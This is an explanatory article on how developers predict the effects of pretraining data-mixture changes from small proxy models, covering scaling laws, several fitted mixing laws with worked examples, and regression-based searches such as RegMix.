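# Predicting the effects of pretraining data-mixture changes from small experiments

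## Data mixtures and small test runs

The pretraining data mixture of a large language model is the set of proportions in which developers sample its training text from sources such as web pages, computer code and encyclopedias. Developers usually choose these proportions by training small models on several candidate mixtures, comparing the results, and extrapolating to the large model they mean to build. Data teams at the leading AI companies do this routinely, according to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), although researchers only partly understand when the conclusions hold at full scale.

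### Tokens, loss and mixtures

A language model processes text as tokens, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, which are numerical weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

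Developers measure progress by validation loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token of held-out text (text they kept out of training). A lower loss is better. If the model gives a token a probability of one in eight, that token adds 3 bits to the total before averaging.

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, splits the text. On a sample of English, Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token and Llama 2's averages 3.17, so a loss of 3 bits per token is about 0.76 bits per character with Llama 3's tokenizer and 0.95 with Llama 2's. To compare models across tokenizers, many developers therefore use bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes (one byte is roughly one English character).

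A domain is a group of documents that developers treat as one unit when they set proportions. They may group documents by source, language or topic. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a mixture as a list of nonnegative weights, one per domain, that add up to one. Each weight is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from that domain. Mathematicians call the set of all such lists the probability simplex.

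With three domains, such as web text, code and encyclopedia text, the simplex is a triangle. Each corner represents training on one domain alone, the centre gives each domain a third, and the mixture (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is a point inside the triangle. Raising the share of code lowers the share of something else, so an experiment on "more code" also tests less web text or less encyclopedia text. The number of possible mixtures grows quickly with the number of domains. In steps of ten percentage points, there are 66 mixtures of three domains, 1,001 of five and 92,378 of ten.

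A data recipe specifies the mixture as well as the sources, the filters and the removal of duplicates. The proportions in the mixture also determine how often a run repeats its data. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that code made up 35.5% of Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens, or 8.44 trillion. Reflection had only 3.65 trillion distinct tokens of code, so the run made an average of 2.3 passes over them. English web text had almost the same share of the mixture, but the run made only 1.5 passes over it on average.

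### Compute and scaling laws

Engineers count the cost of training in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. A standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. About two of the six operations per parameter and token go into computing the prediction, and about four into working out how to change the parameter. For Llama 3 the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is the figure that Meta reports. In a mixture-of-experts model, where only part of the network handles any given token, N is the number of active parameters. Beam has 501 billion parameters but 23.4 billion active ones, and the formula puts its pretraining at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

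A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the size of a run. The best-known form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and it corresponds to the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The exponents set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. With α = 0.35, doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of A/N^α and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

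A run is compute-optimal when no other division of the same compute between parameters and tokens would give a lower loss. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law gives the loss as a function of N, and the optimum is the N that minimizes it. If the two exponents are equal, the optimum satisfies (D/N)^α = B/A, so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same for every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats this derivation and shows that the familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to B ≈ 2.85A when the exponent is about 0.35. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimum in three ways and found each time that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other groups have since reproduced this result. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla,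 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, points out that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use of a model will often choose a smaller one and train it for longer, since each answer then takes less compute. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter. The compute-optimal ratio also varies with the data and the set-up. Meta's own fit gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, a ratio of about 41.

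The formula has no term for the data mixture. Each mixture has its own constants in principle, and the curves of two mixtures may cross as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained on less than one full pass over their data, so their fit does not cover the repeated data that runs like Beam's now use.

Developers extrapolate from small runs because trying every mixture at full size is too expensive. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that a developer can typically train such a large model only once. Reflection pretrained Beam in just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, so trying the 66 coarse mixtures of three domains one after another would occupy those GPUs for about five years. By contrast, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the compute used for the single Llama 3 run would be enough to train about 300,000 such models.

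### From candidate recipes to one large run

Developers usually start with a set of candidate recipes and train a proxy model on each. A proxy model is a small model used only to inform a decision about a larger one. Developers record each proxy's validation loss or benchmark score and use the results to pick a recipe for the target run. Wang and colleagues describe a data team that runs the proxies and recommends a recipe, and a separate training team that then tunes the target run's learning rate and other settings to suit that recipe.

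Statisticians use this design in other fields and call it a mixture experiment, one in which the outcome depends on the proportions of the ingredients. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) treats the proxy runs as design points and a formula fitted to their results as a response surface over the simplex of possible mixtures. With such a surface, a developer can choose a mixture that no proxy was trained on, as the Allen Institute for AI did for its Olmo 3 models. Applying the results to the target model requires assuming rank invariance, which means that mixtures would rank in the same order for large models as for small ones.

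How small a proxy can be depends on the developer's budget and on what the developer cares about. Many teams use mid-sized proxies with long training, which *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes as accurate but too expensive for many research institutes. Very small proxies are affordable but tend to be inaccurate for mathematics and code because they have not trained for long enough.

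Llama 3 is an early and fairly well documented example. Meta trained several small models on one mixture, used them to predict how a large model would perform on it, and repeated the procedure for other mixtures. It then trained a larger model on the most promising candidate and checked it on benchmarks. The final mixture had roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The scaling-law runs used up to 10²² FLOPs each, and the target run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of them. Meta did not publish the rejected mixtures or their scores, so outsiders cannot judge how close the alternatives came.

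Reflection's account of Beam is more recent and more exact. Its engineers tested every recipe change, including mixture changes, on a "ladder" of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter. They first fitted a baseline curve, L = aC^b + c, which gives the existing recipe's loss at any compute C. For each change, they calculated how much compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss. If the baseline needs 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs to match the loss a new mixture reaches with 1.0 × 10²¹, the mixture's compute efficiency is 1.10. The team treated differences under 5% as noise, found little signal in models below half a billion active parameters, and accepted a change only if the gain held across model sizes and did not harm stability or benchmark results.

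Reflection also matched how often the small model and the target model repeated their code data. A rung with a tenth of Beam's training tokens needs 844 billion tokens of code, which could all come from the 3.65 trillion available without repetition. Beam itself would have to repeat code. Reflection therefore cut the code pool for that rung to a tenth as well, so that the small model passed over its code about 2.3 times, as Beam later did.

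According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the finished base model matched the performance the ladder predicted on code and web text. This is good evidence that one recipe's loss can follow a smooth curve over four orders of magnitude of compute. It is weaker evidence that the right recipe was chosen, because nobody trained the rejected recipes at Beam's size.

A proxy can also save compute through shorter training. Hugging Face ran its mixture experiments for *SmolLM3*, a 3-billion-parameter model, on models of the same size. The main run that followed used 11.2 trillion tokens and took 24 days on 384 GPUs.

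Companies that keep their models closed publish far less than this. Developers that release their model weights often disclose little more about their data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most releases for documenting their training with little more than a total token count. European regulators have a template for public summaries of training content, which Hugging Face, already an open developer, completed in its *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers what went into a model, so a developer can fill it in without describing any proxy experiments. Published reports also favor what worked, as Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) acknowledges, so failed extrapolations are probably more common than the published record suggests.

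### Four different predictions

Developers use small experiments to make at least four kinds of prediction: the loss of the target run, the ranking of the candidate recipes, the best mixture among all possible proportions, and whether there is an abrupt change, such as a capability that is absent up to some share of code and strong above it. Success at one kind of prediction does not guarantee success at the others. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a developer varies the share of code, holds encyclopedia text at 10%, and fills the rest with web text. The developer has two forecasting methods, P and Q, based on proxies at three of the four mixtures, and has the budget to train all four target models afterwards.

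| Share of code | Target loss, forecast P | Target loss, forecast Q | Target loss, actual | Coding-task accuracy, proxies | Coding-task accuracy, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.01 | 2.32 | 2.02 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 2.02 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 0% | 1% |
| 25% | no proxy | no proxy | 1.98 | no proxy | 2% |
| 30% | 2.00 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0% | 60% |

Forecast P predicts values very accurately, with no error above 0.02. But the differences between mixtures are just as small, and P ranks them in the wrong order. Its decision accuracy, the share of pairs for which it picks the mixture that performs better at target scale, is one in three. This is a realistic case, since competing mixtures often perform similarly. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) reports that laws fitted to small runs predicted loss well in larger runs across different mixtures. Such predictions establish the ranking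 only where their errors are smaller than the gaps between mixtures.

Forecast Q's loss predictions are off by 0.25 or more, but it ranks every pair of recipes correctly. Q is therefore the better tool for choosing a recipe, which is all some developers want from their proxies. Droste and colleagues, for example, used theirs to select a family of datasets and did not try to predict the final model's absolute performance.

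A small experiment can correctly identify the better of two data mixtures but greatly overestimate how much it will help a larger model. Meta's team added the training problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, in the last phase of Llama 3's training. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on held-out GSM8K questions rose by 24%, but the 405-billion-parameter model's gain was negligible.

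Even a perfect ranking covers only the mixtures being compared. Q correctly ranks 20% code first among the three mixtures that had proxies, but the best of the four target runs had 25%. Fitting a curve helps somewhat, since a parabola through Q's three forecasts has its lowest point at 22%. Sometimes a method finds the best mixture but misorders the poor ones, which doesn't change which mixture is chosen.

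The last two columns concern the abrupt change in the target runs, where accuracy on the coding task rises from 2% to 60% as the share of code increases from 25% to 30%. Neither set of loss forecasts shows any sign of this jump. The developer who follows Q ends up with a model that cannot do the task, while the one who follows P gets the capability by luck, after ranking the mixtures wrongly. Measuring the proxies' accuracy more carefully would not help either developer, because all the proxies score zero and would also score zero if the capability never appeared at any size.

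## Laws that predict loss from mixture proportions

The parabola through forecast Q's three points is a crude mixing law, a fitted formula that predicts the loss at proportions nobody has trained on. Almost any smooth curve works when only one share varies, but with seven or twenty domains, the choice of formula determines how many proxy models a developer has to train. Some formulas also build in an assumption about whether the best mixture can change as the model grows.

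### The exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with just two domains, GitHub code and web text. They trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures with between 25% and 75% code. After subtracting a constant from each domain's loss, they found that the logarithm of what remained fell in a straight line as that domain's share rose. For M domains they extended this pattern to

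L_i(r) = c_i + k_i exp(t_i1 r_1 + t_i2 r_2 + … + t_iM r_M)

Here L_i is the validation loss on domain i, and r_j is the share of domain j in training. The constant c_i is the loss that no change of mixture can remove for a given model size and length of training. The factor k_i, normally positive, scales the rest of the loss. Each t_ij describes how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i, so the coefficients with j different from i represent interactions between domains. If c_i is fixed at zero, the formula becomes a log-linear regression, one of the models the next section compares.

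Moving one percentage point of the mixture from domain b to domain a multiplies the removable loss on domain i by exp(0.01 × (t_ia − t_ib)). Because the shares add up to one, adding the same number to every t_ij for a given i only rescales k_i, so only the differences between coefficients matter. Domain j therefore helps with domain i if its coefficient is lower than that of the data it replaces. Ye and colleagues instead read a negative t_ij as a sign that domain j helps.

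They fitted these coefficients for five broad domains of the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. Most domains had little effect on one another, and the loss on each depended mainly on its own share of the mixture. But dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, and code and mathematics raised the loss on prose.

Ye and colleagues chose the formula by comparing four candidates on 32 mixtures of code, books and web text. They fitted each candidate to 24 mixtures and tested it on the other eight. The exponential law's mean errors on those eight were 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web text, which is 4% to 8% of the error from always guessing the midpoint of the observed losses. A sum of separate exponentials, one per domain, was about as accurate but needed more coefficients. The researchers expected many formulas to work, because proportions lie between zero and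 one and a new mixture usually falls among those already tried. A close fit is therefore only weak evidence that the exponential form is correct.

A developer's validation set often doesn't divide cleanly into the training domains. Ye and colleagues therefore model its loss as a weighted sum over hidden domains, normally 30, each with its own exponential. They fit the weights along with the other coefficients. This turns the law into a small neural network, and they combine several such fits to make the predictions more stable. The version they use for real decisions is much more flexible than the one-line formula, but harder to interpret.

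### A worked example

Suppose a share r of the training data comes from domain 1 and the rest from domain 2, with these invented coefficients:

L1 = 2.0 + 1.2 exp(−1.5r)

L2 = 1.8 + 0.9 exp(−2(1 − r))

The developer wants to minimize L1 + L2. As r increases, L1 falls at the rate 1.8 exp(−1.5r) and L2 rises at the rate 1.8 exp(−2(1 − r)). The sum is lowest where these rates are equal, so 1.5r = 2(1 − r), which gives r = 4/7.

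| Share of domain 1 | L1 | L2 | Sum | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.765 | 2.022 | 4.787 | 0.096 |
| 0.50 | 2.567 | 2.131 | 4.698 | 0.007 |
| 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 2.509 | 2.182 | 4.691 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 2.420 | 2.294 | 4.714 | 0.023 |
| 0.90 | 2.311 | 2.537 | 4.848 | 0.157 |

Choosing r = 0.5, seven percentage points below the optimum of 4/7, raises the loss by only about 0.007. Near the minimum, the increase is roughly 1.34 times the square of the error in r, so a developer who gets the proportions slightly wrong loses little. This flatness also makes the optimum hard to locate, because telling r = 0.5 from r = 4/7 requires predicting the difference between their losses to within 0.007.

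The sum changes little because two larger changes nearly cancel. Going from 4/7 to 0.5 raises L1 by 0.058 and lowers L2 by 0.051. If the developer cares about a skill that depends on domain 1 alone, the error matters more, because L1 rises about eight times as much as the sum.

### Extrapolating to a model with 1 billion parameters

The coefficients of the exponential law hold for one model size and one length of training. To reach a larger target without training many models of its size, Ye and colleagues nest three laws:

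1. For each mixture and each small model, fit the loss over training steps S with L(S) = E₁ + B/S^β and extrapolate to the target's number of steps.
2. For each mixture, fit those extrapolated losses across model sizes with L(N) = E₂ + A/N^α and extrapolate to the target's size.
3. Fit the exponential law to the resulting predictions, one per mixture, and find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

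They fitted separate scaling laws for training steps and model size because fitting the full scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues jointly proved unstable. The nested method fits the mixing law only after extrapolating the losses, so the best mixture can change with scale.

For their main test, they trained models of 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters for 30 billion tokens each on 20 mixtures of RedPajama, a seven-domain public dataset. They used these runs to predict the loss on the Pile for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Compared with RedPajama's default, the predicted best mixture cut the two web-crawl domains from 82% of the data to 37.5% and raised scientific papers from 2.5% to 25%.

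The 1-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture matched the default model's final loss after 73% of the steps. By the end of training, its loss was as low as the default mixture would reach with 48% more steps. The 48% is an extrapolation from the law for training steps, because nobody trained the default model that long. The new mixture also gave a lower loss than mixtures from DoReMi and DoGE, two earlier automatic methods for setting domain weights.

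This is a success at the target's scale, but it is weaker evidence about ranking than it seems. The actual losses were somewhat higher than predicted. The predicted order of the default and optimized mixtures was correct, but they were only one pair, and very different from each other. The default was also never tuned for the Pile, so some of the gain probably comes from optimizing the mixture for the validation set.

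The experiment's 80 small runs also used about 5.7 times the compute of the single target run, by the researchers' own formula. They expect the overhead to be between a fiftieth and a fifth of the target run's compute if the laws can extrapolate across a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute. To support this, they predicted a 1-billion-parameter model's loss at 250,000 steps from its first 40,000 steps, and a 7.25-billion-parameter model's loss from models with under 100 million parameters. They did not combine extrapolations this long in a test of mixtures.

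Each step of the nesting can add error. In the researchers' checks, the law for training steps had a mean error of 0.02, and the law for model size had a mean error of 0.003. Errors that varied by 0.02 between mixtures would obscure differences as small as the 0.007 in the worked example.

### Proportion and data volume in one formula

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, put the domain's share and the length of training into a single law:

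L_i(r_i, s) = (A_i / r_i^α_i) × (B_i / s^β_i + C_i)

Here s is the number of training steps. The second bracket is an ordinary curve of loss against training steps, and the first factor scales that curve according to the domain's share. If α_i is 0.05, for example, halving the domain's share raises its loss by 3.5% at every step.

The formula has no terms for interactions between domains, so adding code affects the loss on prose only by reducing prose's share. This keeps the number of coefficients at five per domain, whereas the exponential law needs more per domain as domains are added. Ye and colleagues had considered a power law of this kind and rejected it because it gives an infinite loss when a domain's share is zero. A real model trained without code still predicts code better than that because of what it learns from other domains.

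Ge and colleagues fitted the law to models of about 280 million parameters. They reported a mean relative error below 0.2% when extrapolating to the end of training, and below 1% for the worst domain. The extrapolation was short, because they recorded the loss every 5 billion tokens up to about 100 billion and held back only the last point.

Predicting new mixtures is a harder test. When fitted to four mixtures and used to predict two others, the law explained an average of 97% of the variance in loss on the Pile's 22 domains, with a low of 79% for the worst domain, and 99% on the seven domains of another dataset, SlimPajama. These percentages measure fit along each domain's training curve, where loss falls a great deal whatever the mixture. A high percentage therefore reflects how well the law fits the shape of the curve more than how well it predicts the differences between mixtures.

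The law also implies whether the best mixture changes with longer training. At the mixture with the lowest total loss, a small increase in any domain's share must bring the same benefit, so α_i A_i r_i^(−α_i−1) × (B_i/s^β_i + C_i) is equal for all domains. If the bracket shrinks by the same factor in every domain as training continues, the best shares stay the same. Otherwise they shift towards the domains whose loss is falling more slowly. The formula has no term for model size, so applying its best mixture to a larger model means assuming that the mixture carries over. Ge and colleagues did this with models of about 1 billion parameters, and their mixture gave better average scores on three question-answering tests than the default and DoReMi mixtures.

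### Additive and joint laws

Mustafa Shukor and colleagues at Apple and Sorbonne University brought model size into the formula in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*. With h_i for the share of domain i, their additive law for the loss on one target domain is

L = E + 1/(C_1 h_1^γ_1 + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

This is the law of Hoffmann and colleagues with one extra term for the mixture. It has the form L = f(h) + g(N, D), so the difference in loss between mixtures h and h′ is always f(h) − f(h′). If one mixture's loss is 0.03 lower than another's with a small model, the law predicts the same gap at every size, and therefore the same best mixture. This also holds for the sum of losses on several target domains, since each loss has the same form. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that choosing the additive law essentially amounts to assuming that rankings stay the same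 across scales. A developer who fits the law therefore cannot use the result as evidence that they do.

The joint law replaces the constants A and B with functions of the mixture:

A^h = (C^A_1 h_1 + … + C^A_k h_k)^γ^A and B^h = (C^B_1 h_1 + … + C^B_k h_k)^γ^B

The benefit of a larger model now depends on the data mixture. At the best mixture, the slopes of f(h), A^h/N^α and B^h/D^β must balance, and the last two slopes shrink as N and D grow. The best mixture can therefore change as N and D grow, but it changes by less and less as it approaches the mixture that minimizes f alone.

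Using the earlier two-domain sum as f illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that a small model size raises loss more for mixtures rich in domain 1, so that A^h/N^α contributes 0.27r plus a constant at 100 million parameters. The best r is then 0.47. With α = 0.35, making the model a hundred times larger shrinks the 0.27r term to 0.054r, and the best r rises to 0.55. Training the large model on the small model's best mixture raises its loss by only about 0.009, despite the shift of eight percentage points, because the loss curve is flat near the optimum.

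Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to text models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on up to 46 billion tokens from seven SlimPajama domains. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The mean relative error was 1.39% for the additive law and 1.30% for the joint law.

The joint law's advantage comes from one domain, Wikipedia, where its error was 2.09%, against 4.45% for the additive law. The additive law was more accurate on five of the seven domains, and its error on GitHub code was less than half the joint law's (1.17% against 2.51%). The joint law's additional coefficients always improve the fit to the small runs, but they can also fit noise that does not carry over to larger models. This experiment gives only weak evidence that mixture and scale interact.

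The evaluation covered four mixtures at 3 billion parameters and one at 7 billion, so it tested the accuracy of predicted losses much more than the ranking of mixtures. An error of 1.3% on a loss of 2.5 is about 0.03, several times the penalties in the examples above. The researchers then used the additive law to choose two mixtures and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each for 150 billion tokens. One mixture was chosen to minimize the average loss on the training domains, and the other to minimize the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset used for alignment. Each model had the lowest loss on its own target, ahead of models trained on a uniform mixture and on SlimPajama's default. This shows that the additive law can find a good mixture for a model five times larger than any it was fitted to. The researchers did not train a text model on the joint law's choice for comparison.

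About 10 mixtures were enough to fit the laws for three or four domains, and about 20 for six or eight. The researchers held the learning rate constant, which made every intermediate point in a run usable as a measurement. In a smaller check with the decaying learning rate that most developers use, no domain's share of the best four-domain mixture changed by more than two percentage points.

### Whether the best mixture moves with scale

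The ranking of mixtures can change with model size and training time, even when data is plentiful. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues ranked 20 RedPajama mixtures by the loss of models of several sizes, all trained for 30,000 steps. The largest subset that kept the same order across all sizes contained only 10 mixtures. When they instead varied the training time of the 70-million-parameter model, the largest such subset contained 11. Good mixtures still tended to stay good, and some of the rank changes may have involved mixtures with nearly equal losses. Repeating scarce data causes further shifts, which a later section covers.

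Ye and colleagues also cite AutoScale, by Kang and colleagues (2024), among the studies that found that rankings vary with model size and training tokens. AutoScale accounts for both the mixture and the amount of data in one law. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) argues that the exponential law needs another variable to extrapolate to larger models. It proposes its own law and reports that the resulting mixtures beat those of baseline methods on benchmarks, in models with up to 55 billion parameters (1.2 billion active).

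The best mixture under a fitted law can also change with scale in ways that make little practical difference. Shukor and colleagues applied the joint law to models trained on both text and images. The best share of text rose with model size, and documents that mix text and images became less useful with longer training. Yet models trained on the additive law's single mixture performed about as well as models whose mixtures were adjusted for each size.

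Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a theory of why the optimum should move. They treat each domain as a long list of skills, ordered from common to rare, whose frequencies follow a power law. The domains share the common skills, such as basic grammar, but have separate rare ones. A model with limited capacity learns the skills that reduce its training loss most. If it learns the skills of domain i down to position x_i on the list, the unlearned skills add c_i x_i^(−b_i) to the loss on that domain.

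Raising the share of code makes rare coding skills more valuable to learn, and these skills take up capacity that would otherwise go to rare skills in other domains. Dai and Zheng call this capacity competition, and it explains how more code can worsen the loss on prose.

Capacity competition alone would make the choice of mixture trivial. Training always divides capacity so as to minimize the loss weighted by the training shares. If the developer cares equally about two domains, the best mixture would be half and half at every scale. In practice the best training mixture often differs considerably from the target weights. Dai and Zheng therefore add a term for noise, because a model learns a skill imperfectly if it has seen few examples:

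L_i ≈ c_i x_i(h, N)^(−b_i) + A_i (D h_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

D h_i is the number of training tokens from domain i. The noise term shifts the best mixture towards domains that are harder to learn. Training a model of the same size on more tokens reduces the noise, so the best mixture moves back towards the target weights. Training a larger model on the same number of tokens makes capacity matter less, so the best mixture shifts further towards the hard domains. When a developer increases both, the direction of the shift depends on whether the noise term or the capacity term falls faster.

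This theory and the laws of Shukor and colleagues predict different losses at very large scales. In Dai and Zheng's formula, every mixture that includes all the domains approaches the same loss E_i as N and D grow without limit. In the additive and joint laws, the term f(h) remains, so a poor mixture still has a higher loss. Models of a few billion parameters are too small to show which prediction is right.

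Dai and Zheng compared the formulas on 64 models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 Pile domains. They fitted each formula to some of the models and used it to predict the losses of the others.

| Law | Number of coefficients | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 323 | 6.99% | 0.059 |
| BiMix | 34 | 2.96% | 0.144 |
| Additive | 595 | 2.21% | 0.052 |
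| Capacity competition only | 51 | 2.06% | 0.051 |
| Capacity competition and noise | 85 | 1.53% | 0.034 |

The full theory had the lowest error on both measures and used about a seventh as many coefficients as the additive law. The ranking of the exponential law and BiMix is less certain because the exponential law had the larger relative error but the smaller absolute error. The two measures disagree so strongly that the paper may have two entries swapped. The formulas were also fitted to at most 64 mixtures, which favors those with few coefficients.

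Two tests at larger scales give more direct evidence on whether the best mixture changes with scale. Dai and Zheng fitted their law to models with 200 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens from four domains, which were Wikipedia, GitHub, the question-and-answer site StackExchange and old books. They used the law to calculate the best mixture for that scale and for a model with 700 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens, then trained the larger model on each mixture. The mixture calculated for the larger scale gave a lower loss than both the one calculated for the smaller scale and the one from the additive law.

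In the other test, they scaled from 122 million parameters and 10 billion tokens to 1 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens, with seven domains. Adjusting the mixture for scale again gave a lower loss than keeping the mixture that was best for the small model. But the adjusted mixture only tied with one from the additive law, which Shukor and colleagues had fitted to runs from a wide range of sizes, including the target's. A fixed mixture can therefore do just as well if the developer estimates it from models near the target's size, though these proxies take more compute.

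These tests suggest that the best mixture probably changes as models grow from the smallest proxies to about 1 billion parameters. They cover compute increases of about 7 and 25 times, whereas Meta's target model for Llama 3 used 3,800 times as much compute as its largest scaling-law runs. Dai and Zheng plot the losses but don't give the margins in the main text, so it is hard to tell how much a developer's loss would rise if they ignored the change in the best mixture. In the worked example, loss varies little near the best mixture, which suggests that the increase would often be small.

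### What the formulas assume

All these laws assume that loss changes smoothly with the mixture and with scale. The exponential law and BiMix also assume that, when a domain's own data helps, the loss on that domain falls fastest at the smallest shares and then levels off. Neither can fit a curve that starts flat and then drops, which is what we would see if a model learned almost nothing from a domain until its share passed some level. The additive law can start flat if γ_i is greater than one, but its mixture term does not depend on N, so the drop would come at the same share in every model.

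The coefficients also depend on the range of mixtures tested. Ge and colleagues used domain shares from 0.07% to 73% and caution that their law may not hold under extreme conditions. Shukor and colleagues describe a grid that keeps every domain above a minimum share of 10%. With seven domains, that minimum would cap each domain at 40%. Such a grid suits a search among balanced mixtures, but it doesn't show how loss changes as a domain goes from almost absent to modestly represented.

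A developer can choose a suitable formula and still get the coefficients wrong. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Aioli* that several existing methods amount to minimizing average loss under an assumed mixing law. They found that these methods set the coefficients inaccurately, which explained the methods' inconsistent results. The method proposed in *Aioli* repeatedly estimates the coefficients during training and adjusts the mixture to match. It improved on mixtures that the other methods had learned from shorter runs.

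Fitting works best when the small proxy models are learning a domain, because their loss on it then changes with its share of the mixture. If the domain is too rare or too difficult for them, changing its share barely affects that loss. The fitted effect is then close to zero, so the law predicts almost no benefit from a larger share, even if a larger model would learn the domain abruptly.

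## Searching for a mixture by regression on many small runs

The mixing laws in the previous section fix the shape of the loss surface in advance, and the proxy runs supply only the coefficients. A developer who can afford more proxies can assume less about the shape. The usual method is to train a swarm, a set of proxy models that each use a different mixture, and to fit a general-purpose regression to the results:

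1. Draw several dozen to several hundred mixtures at random.
2. Train a proxy on each one and record its validation loss or benchmark scores.
3. Fit a regression that takes the domain shares as inputs and predicts the loss.
4. Compute the predicted loss of a very large number of new mixtures and pick the lowest.
5. Train the target model on that mixture.

The last step assumes rank invariance.

Most developers draw the mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. It has one positive parameter per domain. A domain's average share is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum makes the samples cluster more tightly around the averages. Suppose web text, code and encyclopedia text make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the available tokens. With parameters of 3, 1.5 and 0.5, the share of web text averages 60%, with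 a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With parameters of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the average is the same, but the standard deviation is 47 points, and most samples consist almost entirely of one domain.

### RegMix

In *REGMIX*, the best-known version of this method, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the 17 domains of the Pile that raise no copyright problems. Their Dirichlet parameters were proportional to each domain's share of the available text and summed to between 0.1 and 5, so the swarm included both of the extremes just described. They trained 512 proxies of 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, and aimed to predict the loss on Pile-CC, the Pile's general web text.

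Two regressions were fitted to the same runs. Linear regression gives each domain a single coefficient, so it predicts the same effect from one more percentage point of code whatever the rest of the mixture contains. LightGBM adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each tree divides the mixtures into groups by thresholds, such as whether code exceeds 8%, and predicts one value per group. Each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. Trees can represent interactions between domains, but they need more data than linear regression.

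Liu and colleagues then tested the rankings on mixtures outside the swarm, 256 for the small models and 64 for 1-billion-parameter models trained on 25 billion tokens. The table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual ranks, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Regression | 1M-parameter models | 60M-parameter models | 1B-parameter models |
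|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.901 | 0.893 | 0.880 |
| LightGBM | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.971 |

The correlation barely fell when the models were a thousand times larger and trained 25 times longer. Liu and colleagues took this as direct confirmation of rank invariance. The swarm used only about 2% of the compute of one 1-billion-parameter run. For a fixed budget, training more proxies helped more than training each one longer. Training 512 models on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better rankings than training 128 on 0.8 billion each.

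To choose a mixture, they averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the averaged mixture had a lower Pile-CC loss than any of the 64 test models. It also scored higher on benchmarks, averaging about 49.0% on the 13 tasks with reported results for both, against 47.9% for the best of the 64.

Most of RegMix's benchmark improvement over the Pile's default mixture came from using more web text, which does not require a regression. Its mixture was 87% Pile-CC, the Pile's web text. On a set of 14 tasks, RegMix averaged 47.3% and the default mixture 45.1%, but a model trained on Pile-CC alone, without any proxies, reached 46.8%. In a repeat with five runs per mixture and a different set of tasks, RegMix averaged 41.5% and Pile-CC alone 41.2%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3. Liu and colleagues had also chosen Pile-CC loss as the goal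 because it tracked benchmark scores best among their 64 large models, and a developer who can train only one large model would not know this.

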